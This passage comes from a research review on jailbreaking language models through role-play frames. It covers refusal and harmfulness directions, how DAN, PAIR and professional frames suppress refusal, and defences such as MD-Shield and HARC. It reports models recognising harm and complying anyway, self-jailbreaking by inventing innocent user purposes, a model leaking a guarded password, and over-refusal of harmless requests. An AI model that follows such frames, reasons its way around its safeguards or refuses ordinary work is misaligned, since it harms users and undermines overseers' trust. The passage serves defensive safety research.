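where D is the sum of the ratings, M is the worst single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term makes up for the greater number of chances to slip in a long scene. A character with two lapses, rated 3 and 2, in a scene of four turns would score 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 2.8.

The average role-playing score fell from 3.21 for paragons to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed but good characters and egoists, which is also where harmful answers jumped in Qwen3-32B.

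Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which teaches models to be honest and considerate. Among villains, the negative traits with the largest penalties were hypocrisy (3.55), deceit (3.54) and selfishness (3.52). Models played Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive bully in *Trainspotting*, much better than scheming characters such as Kate in *East of Eden*. When Claude Opus 4.1 played two calculating fantasy rulers, it wrote their battle of wits as a shouting match.

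Safety training is a plausible cause, but the scores don't establish it. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 were the worst at playing villains among the 18 models and settings on the leaderboard, although the researchers single out the Claude models as strongly safety-trained. Claude Opus 4.1's score fell by 0.45 between the second and third levels, close to the average fall of 0.43. Among the ten most common traits, the heaviest villain penalty reported was 3.74 for loyalty, a trait that safety training is unlikely to discourage.

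Most of the apparent conflict with MD-Trace comes from treating two different measures as one. Role fidelity depends on whether the character behaves consistently, not on whether the dialogue contains usable help with a crime. A model can write a wooden villain who explains exactly how to do something dangerous, or a subtle one who explains nothing.

In Claude's shouting match, one of the rulers, a master manipulator, reveals the location of a key and gets almost nothing in return. The grader deducted five points because such a character would never give up the information so easily. Making a villain reveal too much is bad acting, but it's just what an attacker wants. GLM-4.6, which ranked highest on the leaderboard for playing villains, had the same two characters probe each other with hints and smiles, and neither revealed much.

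DeepSeek-V3 came seventeenth out of 18 at playing villains, but this evidently didn't protect it from jailbreaks. In Zhou and colleagues' test, it gave unsafe answers to 81.4% of the WildJailbreak prompts when it had no protective role.

Better role-play may still carry a risk. Tang and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B on role-play dialogue in which villains supplied between none and half of the examples. The versions trained on a larger share of villains matched characters' knowledge and style better, but scored worse on questions about bias and offensive language. This only partly supports the prediction that higher role fidelity makes a model less safe, because the safety questions were multiple choice, and a worse score on them doesn't necessarily mean that a model will explain how to build a bomb.

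Comparing different models can't show whether better acting makes a model easier to attack, because the models differ in much more than acting ability. A better experiment would put harmful requests to several versions of one model, trained to different levels of role fidelity, and score each reply separately on how well it fits the character and how much usable help it contains. If developers could raise the first score without raising the second, they could make a model better at writing villains without making it easier to attack through them.

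## Measurements inside open models

A model that writes "this is harmful, but I should stay in character" may not be describing what led to its answer. With an open-weight model, researchers can examine the numbers it computes while processing the prompt instead of relying on its written reasoning. Several teams have used these numbers to test whether the model still represents a request as harmful inside a game or story and, if so, why it answers anyway.

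### How a vector can stand for harm

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it, partly by drawing on earlier tokens. Mathematicians call such a list a vector and treat it as a point in space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. In the models discussed here, the list has thousands of numbers, so the space has thousands of dimensions, but lengths and angles work the same way.

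To find a direction that might stand for harm, researchers run the model on many harmful requests and average the vectors, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. Suppose the vectors have only two dimensions, the harmful average is (5, 2), and the harmless average is (1, 2). The difference is (4, 0), so the averages differ only along the first axis, and a new request far along that axis resembles the harmful ones.

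The difference captures whatever separates the two groups, which may not be harm. If all the harmful requests were about weapons and all the harmless ones about cooking, the direction might represent weapons. Researchers therefore also change the model's internal state along the direction and check whether its behaviour changes as they expected.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). At many places in each model, they measured how its internal state differed between 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and they kept the difference, called a direction, that most affected refusal. When they added this direction to the internal state, the models refused harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the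 health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they removed the direction, the models answered harmful requests that they would normally refuse. Refusal thus depended heavily on one fairly simple direction, which the wording of a prompt might also weaken.

Later work suggests that refusal depends on more than a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that families of directions can control refusal. *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) examines requests in altered scripts, such as English with digits in place of some letters, and finds that when a model can read such text well, its refusals depend on something the usual direction doesn't capture. Other researchers have identified components of refusal specific to role play and hypothetical framing. A low reading along one refusal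 direction therefore doesn't prove that the model has lost every tendency to refuse.

### Harmfulness and refusal

The direction that Arditi and colleagues found might represent "this request is harmful" or "decline to answer". Ordinary examples can't separate the two, because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, therefore studied harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

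The researchers recorded vectors at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the few formatting tokens that the software adds after it to mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the reply. At the end of the request, the vectors grouped by harmfulness, and harmful requests that the model went on to answer lay close to other harmful requests. At the last formatting token, the vectors grouped by what the model was about to do, and the same requests lay close to harmless ones that the model answered.

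The two directions are nearly perpendicular. In Meta's Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.1, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular.

To test what the directions do, the researchers also gave a model a harmless request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Moving the model's internal state along the harmfulness direction changed its reply from "No" to "Certainly", while moving it along the refusal direction usually left the reply unchanged. A reader of the researchers' post on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, objected that "No" answers the question here rather than declining it. The researchers conceded that the refusal direction may only trigger words typical of refusals, and that models may have no deeper concept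 of declining.

Jailbreak prompts generally produced a weak refusal signal, but some kinds still produced a strong harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness signal and tested it on persuasion prompts that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen2. It detected 75% of them, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text, detected 17.8%. In most of these cases, Qwen2 answered even though it had already computed the information needed to recognize the request as harmful.

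Some of this information seems to come from ordinary text. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, an exploratory post about an open model, reports that directions taken from late in pre-training have a modest effect on the finished chatbot, while those taken after any stage of post-training have a much larger one. Pre-training may therefore give the model a rough notion of harm, which post-training connects more firmly to its behaviour.

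### From the request to the start of the answer

Chowdhury and colleagues applied these methods to role play. They took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and 400 from HarmBench. For each request, they wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and kind of output. The counterpart of the question about cutting down a stop sign might ask about tools for putting one up. This pairing makes a difference between the two averages less likely to reflect the topic.

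Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B received both requests from each pair in each of the four professional frames. Without a frame, the models refused between 41% and 99% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and the collection. Averaged over the four frames, the refusal rate fell to between 0% and 10%.

The frame may not account for the whole drop. For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts came with a short system message describing a helpful assistant, but the framed prompts did not. Gemma doesn't accept system messages, so its two conditions matched in this respect, and its refusal rate on AdvBench still fell from 52.7% to 4.2%.

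The researchers then split the requests that each model had refused in plain form. In one group the frame reversed the refusal, and in the other the refusal held. Within each group, they subtracted the average vector for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. Call this difference r when the requests have no frame and δ when they have one. The researchers measured how much of the original difference survived with the projection score

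score = ⟨δ, r⟩ / ‖r‖².

⟨δ, r⟩ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator, ‖r‖², is the squared length of r. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before in its original direction, and a score of 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

Suppose r is (4, 0), so its squared length is 16. If δ is (3, 1), then ⟨δ, r⟩ is 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12, and the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If δ is (0.4, 0.8), the score is 1.6/16, or 0.10. In the second case, the difference has shrunk to about 22% of r's length and turned away from r's direction, with a cosine of about 0.45. Multiplying the length ratio by the cosine gives the same 0.10.

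The researchers computed the score over the tokens of the request and again over the formatting tokens where the answer begins. These are the averages for AdvBench in the last quarter of each model's layers:

| Model | Refusal reversed: request | Refusal reversed: answer start | Refusal held: request | Refusal held: answer start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
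| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.74 | 0.30 |

When the frame reversed the refusal, the harm signal stayed at 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but was only 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer, compared with 0.26 to 0.30 there when the refusal held. The pattern was the same on HarmBench, with somewhat higher scores. Qwen3 isn't in the table because it refused nothing inside the frames, so there were no refusals to compare.

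The scores at the request were about the same whether or not the frame worked. Like the written reasoning in MD-Trace, this fits competing objectives better than the simplest version of mismatched generalization, in which the model fails to detect the harm. But the model may detect the harm and have learned to refuse only in settings like those in its safety training. That would also be mismatched generalization, and the scores can't distinguish it from a conflict between objectives.

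The way these models work also guarantees part of the high score at the request. A token's vector can depend only on the text before it, so instructions placed after the request can't change the request's vectors. The character and most of the scenario come before the request and could have changed its vectors, but apparently did so only moderately.

The comparison at the start of the answer has a different weakness, because successful frames leave few refusals to study. The academic frame left only four in Llama on AdvBench. Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the analysis using the same reference for both groups and leaving out frames with too few refusals, and the gap remained in all three models. The length of the difference separated the groups most consistently. It shrank more for the reversed refusals in all 20 combinations of model, collection and frame that had both groups, while the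 cosine was lower in only 13.

The scores are averages over many requests, so they don't show that any particular request registered as harmful. The grouping also depends only on whether the model refused, and some of the "reversed" refusals were vague or harmless replies that wouldn't have helped an attacker.

### Which part of the frame matters

In a separate test, the researchers used 457 of the request pairs to compare all eight versions of each frame, from the bare question to the complete text. The results below are averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. The remaining replies neither refused nor gave harmful help.

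| Parts of the frame present | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Character | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Answer instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Character and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Character and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Characters, scenarios and instructions each had little effect alone, but any two together had a large effect. A developer who tested them separately would conclude that none was much of a problem.

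With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the answer instructions increased harmful answers by 38 percentage points. Adding the instructions to the scenario increased them by 54 points, and adding the character to both increased them by 12. The last figure understates the character's effect because the models were already answering most of the requests before it was added. In the three models in the table, adding a character to the scenario alone increased harmful answers by 31 points. When each part's contribution is averaged over the six possible orders of adding them, the character accounts for about 15 of the total 66 points, the scenario for 24 and the instructions for 27.

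The character still mattered less here than in MD-Trace, where switching to self-serving characters added about 57 points in Qwen3-32B. The most likely reason is that Chowdhury and colleagues used professionals, such as a threat analyst and an intelligence officer, who might well have the same scruples as the chatbot's usual Assistant. None of them was selfish or villainous. The comparisons also differed, since MD-Trace compared good characters with bad ones, while this test compared a respectable character with no character. A scenario about a military briefing already suggests who is writing the briefing, so naming the officer may add little.

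Some of the answer instructions' large effect may not come from framing. In the security exercise, they tell the model to work without real-world rules, which is close to a direct jailbreak. The experiment treats each set of instructions as one block, so it can't separate the effect of that command from the effect of the harmless instructions about format.

Grading is another source of doubt, because the language models that judged the replies marked 9,302 of 58,496 verdicts as uncertain. If every uncertain or borderline verdict were wrong in the least favourable way, the scenario would still add 10 points and the instructions 18, but the character's effect could lie anywhere between a fall of 26 points and a rise of 46. The errors are very unlikely to be that one-sided, but the effects of the scenario and instructions are clearly more secure than the character's.

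The models refused about 24% of requests whether the prompt combined a character with a scenario or a scenario with instructions, but they gave harmful answers to 51% of requests in the first case and 66% in the second. Refusal rates alone would also have hidden this difference. The instructions seem to make replies both more frequent and more useful to an attacker.

Internal measurements also suggest that playing a less respectable character can strongly affect a model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a model's internal state is from that of its default Assistant. In one conversation, the researchers told Qwen3 32B to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and its state moved far from the Assistant's. The state moved back as the user then asked for ordinary explanations and how-to advice. When the researchers kept the state within its normal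 range, the model still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

The persona selection model would predict this if the Assistant can stay in control while playing a part. This also suggests that a frame can lose its influence when the conversation turns to familiar tasks. The broker is more like the self-serving characters in MD-Trace than like Chowdhury and colleagues' analysts, which may be why the character has such a visible effect here.

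### Restoring refusal and its side effects

A weak signal at the start of the answer could be a cause of compliance or a by-product of it. To test whether it was a cause, Chowdhury and colleagues left the framed prompt unchanged and edited the model's internal state just before it began to reply, adding back the difference that the frame had removed. In Llama, the best setting restored refusal for all 453 AdvBench requests that the model had refused without the academic frame but complied with when it was added. This result probably overstates how well the edit works, because the researchers used the same requests to design it and choose its setting.

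They then ran a stricter test, working out the edits on one set of requests and applying them to another. The edits moved the model's state towards its average when a particular part of the frame was absent. When the frame had no character, undoing the scenario this way reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 points, depending on the model, and undoing the instructions reduced them by 11 to 35 points. When the frame had a character, the results were much less consistent, and some edits had almost no effect.

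These results show that the model's internal state at the start of its answer helps determine whether it refuses. The edit that undid the scenario's effect isn't a usable defence, because it also increased refusals of the harmless counterparts by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. A patch that only strengthened the refusal signal inside professional frames would probably cause the same over-refusal that Wei and colleagues saw in Claude v1.3.

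Narrower edits seemed more promising. Each layer has several attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. In Llama, the researchers replaced the outputs of three selected heads in one layer with their outputs for the same request without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4 points.

However, the unedited model gave useful help in only 14% of its replies to the harmless requests, and 57% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. An edit can't do much damage to answers this poor, so the small change in refusals doesn't show that the edit would preserve ordinary role play.

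The researchers also tested whether the three heads respond to the difference between carrying out an activity and analysing it. Copying the heads' outputs from one kind of prompt to the other changed the answers, but so did copying them between two differently worded prompts that both asked for analysis. The heads clearly influence refusal, but their function remains unknown.

### Where other attacks fall

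Chowdhury and colleagues studied only role play. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured three kinds of attack on the same scale, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They recorded the harmfulness and refusal signals for successful prompts before and during the model's reply.

| Attack | How it changes the request | Harm signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
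|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | adds a character and orders | present | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR | has another model reword it repeatedly | suppressed | present | strong |
| CodeAttack | hides it in computer code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

Like the professional frames, DAN produces a harm signal that doesn't lead to refusal. The resemblance is suggestive, but DAN also contains direct orders. The measurements don't include a pure story or game, so they don't show whether stories and commands would fall in different places on this scale.

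PAIR is harder to explain because its prompts activated the refusal direction and the models answered anyway. That shouldn't happen if the direction works like a simple switch. The direction may capture only part of what decides a refusal, as the work on multiple directions suggests, or the signal may appear in a late layer, when other parts of the calculation already favour an answer.

For DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again while the model wrote its harmful reply. Chua and colleagues think the signals return too late to change a reply the model has already begun. This explanation would also fit the written reasoning in MD-Trace, where models described a request as harmful and then complied.

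The table suggests that no single internal repair will stop every kind of jailbreak. Strengthening the link between the harm signal and refusal could help against DAN and against new frames that leave the signal intact. It would help less against attacks that hide the harm in code, because the signal is then weaker. Chua and colleagues used the idea to design a training method, also called HARC.

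### Why one jailbreak works on several models

The game that jailbroke GPT-4 in 2023 also worked on chatbots from Google and Anthropic. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) investigated why jailbreaks transfer between models. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak, including role play, to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They ran each prompt ten times on 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families.

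A grader scored every reply from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful and harmful). The researchers defined a prompt's strength on a model as its average score over ten replies. They counted the prompt as also working on a second model if any of that model's ten replies scored at least 0.5. A prompt that got nine refusals and one score of 0.8 from the second model would therefore count as a success, even though its strength on that model would be only 0.08.

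They also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 prompts with the closest vectors in each model, then calculated how much the two sets of neighbours overlapped. For example, with only three neighbours per prompt, if a prompt's neighbours were A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in the other, the models would share two of the four distinct neighbours, for a similarity of 0.5.

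A jailbreak was more likely to transfer from one model to another if it was strong on the first and the two models were similar. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, but the researchers found no highly similar pair that shared few. The relationship between similarity and transfer was closer among models with at least 14 billion parameters. When the researchers made one model more similar to another, jailbreaks also transferred more easily.

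Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit a flaw in how models represent text, beyond any gaps in safety training. Measuring similarity between models on harmless prompts supports this, because the results don't simply reflect which models refuse the same things. But similar models often come from the same developer and may have had similar safety training, so comparing existing models can't fully separate the two explanations.

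If the conclusion is right, it may help explain why jailbreaks survive updates. A new version of a chatbot is often similar to the old one, so a strong jailbreak would tend to keep working unless the developer had trained against it. That training can make a difference, since AIM worked on GPT-4 and failed completely on Claude v1.3. Angell and colleagues pooled all 33 kinds of jailbreak, so their results don't show whether jailbreaks that use stories transfer between models more easily than those that use direct commands.

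### How far the results reach

OpenAI has not released GPT-4's parameters, so outside researchers can't take these measurements on it and can only infer that a similar process occurred when it answered inside a game. The inference is reasonable because the pattern appears in models from three developers, but GPT-4 had different safety training and was far more capable than the models in Chowdhury and colleagues' main experiments.

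The range of frames is also narrow. All four were in English and presented the request as professional work, and none used a fantasy world, a game with points or a story told for its own sake. However, the researchers found the same drop in signal with automatically generated role-play prompts, which succeeded on 46% to 62% of 50 AdvBench requests, depending on the model. This makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to the wording of the four frames.

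None of these studies measured a model before and after a patch using both direct jailbreaks and stories. A drop in the refusal signal can explain how a frame gets an answer, but it doesn't establish that frames are harder to patch than commands. DAN, which combines a frame with commands, produces much the same drop.

Qwen3 14B still gave harmful answers to 91% of the framed AdvBench requests and 88% of the framed HarmBench requests when it reasoned in writing before answering. This test covered only one model and is weak evidence about models trained to apply safety rules while they reason.

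Chowdhury and colleagues also tried the security exercise on Llama 3.1 70B, a larger version of their main test model. Harmful answers rose from 2.5% to 34.2%, and the harm signal again weakened between the request and the start of the answer. But the 70B model still refused 65% of the framed requests, while the 8B model had refused only 8.5% of them.

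## Defences trained into the model

The crudest defence against framing attacks is to train the model to refuse every role-play prompt, which is roughly how Claude v1.3 behaved. Such a model can't voice a villain for a novelist or play a waiter for a language student. Nor can it play a patient for people in medical training to practise on, a use that Zhou and colleagues mention. Refusing every role would also sacrifice some safety, since models playing virtuous characters in MD-Trace were less likely to give harmful answers than models given no character.

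Newer defences are more selective. Some train the model to notice a bad excuse for staying in character or to apply a written rule. Others target its internal signals, the content of its answers, or its default character.

### Refusing in character

Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing-but-Doing*, followed MD-Trace with a defence called MD-Shield. It targets the argument that a character must comply to stay consistent. The model learns to sort each request into one of four types before answering. If the request is purely fictional, such as a magic spell, the model plays along. If the answer would work in the real world, as instructions for a cyberattack would, the model refuses. The other two types are "dual use" and "soft harm", and for soft harm the character suggests something better. When a user asks Celaena Sardothien, the assassin heroine of a fantasy series, to write a defamatory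 letter, she rejects slander and proposes a lawful confrontation based on evidence.

The model has to refuse in character. It must not mention that it is an AI or cite a policy, so it needs a reason the character could have. For example, a thief might refuse out of professional pride, and a villain might find the crime petty.

To make the training examples, Qin and colleagues took cases in which a model had given a harmful answer and had GPT-4 rewrite them. GPT-4 first wrote an inner monologue in which the character is tempted to comply, checks whether the harm would be real, and rejects consistency as an excuse. It then wrote the spoken refusal. The researchers threw out preachy and repetitive replies, which left 180 examples, and mixed in 30% harmless role play to preserve the model's ordinary conversational ability. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the result.

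The table compares MD-Shield with three other defences. STAR-1 was trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, and RealSafe-R1 on 15,000 examples of safety reasoning. SafePath puts a short reminder to think about safety at the start of the model's reasoning. The table gives attack success rates. For the role-play tests, it also gives role fidelity in brackets, on a scale from 0 to 1.

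| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | MD-Shield | RealSafe-R1 | STAR-1 | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD-Trace, new cases | 25.8% (0.95) | 8.6% (0.98) | 5.0% (0.93) | 10.9% (0.96) | 33.0% (0.98) |
| MD-Trace, new characters | 7.8% (0.97) | 4.4% (0.94) | 3.3% (0.94) | 3.3% (0.96) | 8.9% (0.99) |
| SORRY-Bench, role-play part | 6.6% (0.92) | 2.3% (0.91) | 5.2% (0.70) | 2.7% (0.43) | 8.7% (0.91) |
| Persuasion prompts | 40.7% | 6.0% | 0.0% | 6.7% | 35.3% |
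| Shen and colleagues' jailbreaks | 14.2% | 4.8% | 1.6% | 9.8% | 14.0% |

RealSafe-R1 blocked more attacks than MD-Shield on four of the five tests, so a developer who cared only about safety would probably choose it. MD-Shield's advantage is that it keeps the model in character. On SORRY-Bench, a separate collection of unsafe requests, STAR-1 stopped about as many attacks as MD-Shield, but its role fidelity fell to 0.43 because it tended to give generic refusals.

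The fidelity score favours MD-Shield because one of the three yes-or-no checks it averages is whether the model stays in character under safety pressure, which MD-Shield trains it to do. A company that sells role-playing games would want this behaviour, but a user in real distress might be better served by a model that breaks character.

The results on new characters are weaker evidence than those on new cases because the original model already resisted most of these attacks. If each of the 16 characters had the usual five cases, MD-Shield prevented only about three harmful replies. The comparison also uses only harmful requests, so it can't show how often the trained model disrupts a harmless scene. Every test was a single exchange with one small model, whereas Amadon built up his fantasy world before getting bomb instructions from ChatGPT.

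SafePath's reminder slightly worsened results on MD-Trace and barely helped elsewhere. An explicit instruction to spot and refute the excuse did a little better on Llama 3.1 8B, cutting the attack success rate from 44.3% to 35.5%. Qin and colleagues think a model can reason around an instruction in the prompt, and that fine-tuning its reasoning holds up better when an attack gives the model a role to play.

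### Connecting the harm signal to refusal

On DAN prompts, the model's internal harm signal was present but its refusal signal was weak. Chua and colleagues designed HARC to make the two signals appear together. If the model refuses whenever the harm signal is present, a persuasive excuse may matter less.

Let h measure how closely the model's state at the end of a request lines up with the harmfulness direction, and let f measure how closely its state at the start of the reply lines up with the refusal direction. For a harmful request, training tries to reduce

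max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − f),

where m is a target that both numbers should reach. Suppose m is 0.5. A DAN prompt with h = 0.6 and f = 0.1 gives 0 + 0.4, so the model can reduce the penalty only by strengthening refusal. For a harmless request the penalty is max(0, h) + max(0, f), which pushes both signals down. Nothing in the formula links h and f directly. The model learns the connection because harmful examples require both signals and harmless ones require neither.

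HARC applies the same penalties to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the reply, because some attacks hide the harm until the model starts writing. Two further terms train the model to refuse explicitly and to keep its harmless answers close to the original model's.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same requests, which isolates the effect of the penalties. These are some of the attack success rates, along with the share of harmless questions refused on XSTest, a test of over-refusal:

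| Model and training | Nested fictional scenes | Persuasion | Hidden in code | Average of four attacks | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 24.5% | 65.5% | 35.0% | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.0% | 3.7% | 45.5% | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HARC | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, original | 63.7% | 72.8% | 41.7% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
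| Qwen2.5 7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 9.0% | 27.5% | 50.5% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, HARC | 1.0% | 4.0% | 34.0% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

The fall to 1% on nested fictional scenes is the best result here against a fiction-based attack. On one over-refusal test, HARC refused fewer harmless questions than the original models. On a second, refusals rose from 7.4% to 8.1% in Llama and fell from 9.4% to 4.2% in Qwen. Average scores on five tests of general ability hardly changed.

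One rival defence, RepBend, cut Qwen's average attack success even further, to 1.9%, but the model then refused every question in both over-refusal tests.

XSTest consists mostly of short questions outside any story, such as how to kill a Python process, so it can't show whether HARC makes models refuse harmless role play. This is worth testing because Chowdhury and colleagues' edits to the refusal signal made models refuse many harmless requests with a professional framing.

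HARC was least effective against requests hidden in code, because their harm signal is weak and gives the training almost nothing to strengthen. In Llama 3.1 70B, HARC cut this attack's success rate from 68.8% to 24.2% and the other three attacks' rates to under 1%. Combining HARC with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, cut the average success rate in the 8B Llama to 1.5%. In Qwen, the same combination gave an average of 26.0%, double that of HARC alone, so it isn't a reliable improvement.

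Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how HARC works and design prompts against it.

### Reasoning about written rules

A model trained in the usual way has to infer the developer's safety rules from examples of good and bad replies, and the examples may not include many games. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of the rules and training it to reason about them before it answers.

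OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. It puts the relevant rules in the system message, collects the model's reasoning and answers to various requests, and then deletes the rules from the examples. Fine-tuning on the edited examples teaches the model to recall the rules without being shown them. In a second stage, reinforcement learning rewards replies that a grader with access to the rules approves of. People don't have to write any of the answers.

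If this works as intended, it should help against new stories. A rule against helping someone evade the police applies to a request set in a fantasy kingdom as much as to a plain question. In terms of the earlier reward formula, the advantage of refusing would carry over to any frame in which the model recognizes that a rule applies.

According to OpenAI, its o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and better balanced refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. In one example, o1 decoded a disguised request, identified it as a trick, worked through the policy and refused.

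OpenAI (2025) later published a broader test as part of an exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI gave each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations. The reasoning models (o3, o4-mini, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4) were fairly robust, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed much more often. DAN and developer-mode prompts had largely stopped working on the two Claude models.

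A plainer kind of frame still worked on the Claude models, which were most vulnerable to requests rewritten as questions about the past. These requests worked consistently on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but o3 resisted them better. OpenAI checked the replies by hand and concluded that most of the small gap between its reasoning models and Anthropic's came from grading errors, often a tactful redirection marked as a failure.

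Another OpenAI test varied how believable the frame was. OpenAI told each model to act as a mathematics tutor and not to give away answers, then tried to talk it out of the role. All seven model versions resisted the far-fetched attempts, including one that made the tutor a superhero and another set in a game show. Believable changes of role worked much better, especially with a hint of authority or urgency. The most successful prompt came from a supposed fellow tutor who calmly asked to evaluate the model's teaching, and it worked on all but one version. The test involved nothing dangerous, so it measures how well a model keeps to an instruction more than how safe it is, but it suggests that an ordinary professional frame may keep working longer than an extravagant game.

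Reasoning did not always help. In the tutor test, Sonnet 4 without reasoning did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning. In a third test, Opus 4 had to protect a password. It wrote that the user's message was a trick and that it should not fall for it, then revealed the password anyway. Models in MD-Trace similarly noted a harm and went on to help.

The evidence that fits the general claim least well comes from models that nobody attacked. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied open-weight models that developers had trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to under 5% of 313 forbidden questions. Afterwards the rate was between 60% and 95%, using a low threshold on a five-point scale of harm.

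Part of the reason is that the models invented their own frames. Asked plainly how to steal customers' card details, one model assumed the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Others treated a question as hypothetical or meant for a story. Such reasoning appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. In more than 85% of these cases, the model had already written that the request was harmful or illegal. The researchers searched one model's training data for phrases such as "maybe the user" and "fiction" and found none, so the model had not simply copied the habit.

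Yong and Bach found that after a sentence in that model's reasoning invented an innocent purpose, its internal harm signal weakened and its tendency to comply grew. Restoring the signal brought refusals back. This differs slightly from Chowdhury and colleagues' finding that the harm signal at the request survives a role-play frame, but Chowdhury and colleagues measured the signal before the reply, while Yong and Bach followed it through the reasoning.

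The remedy was to add just 50 examples of reasoning about safety to the training data. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. The ability to reason doesn't by itself protect a model against stories, and a model can use that ability to invent the story itself. Training a model to apply safety rules in its reasoning helps, but the failures of Opus 4 show that a model can still reach the right conclusion and act against it.

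Such training can also make a model worse at role play, and so less useful to novelists. GPT-OSS-20B, which learned its safety rules in much the way OpenAI describes, was among the models that best resisted villains in MD-Trace. It also had very low role fidelity, which Qin and colleagues attribute to flat refusals or a collapse of the character.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained to refuse has to decide whether the user means harm, and a framing attack gives it false evidence about the user's intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows how fragile that decision can be. OpenAI's o3 received two requests for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

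Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, trains the model to judge what it is about to say. The model learns three ways to respond: a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers something useful instead. During reinforcement learning, each reply earns

reward = helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A reply that clearly breaks the rules has a safety score of 0 and earns nothing, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but also earns little.

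Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores might suit fiction. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a chemist explains how she made a poison. The scores here are invented. A scene with working instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A scene that conveys the chemist's skill without a usable recipe might score 0.8 and 1, for a reward of 0.8. The model can then stay in character and follow the rules at the same time, which removes some of the conflict behind the theory of competing objectives. However, Yuan and colleagues sort their results by the user's apparent intent and the type of harm, not by whether the request uses a story.

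Researchers tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. In a controlled comparison, two models differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe answers to the malicious requests were also more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

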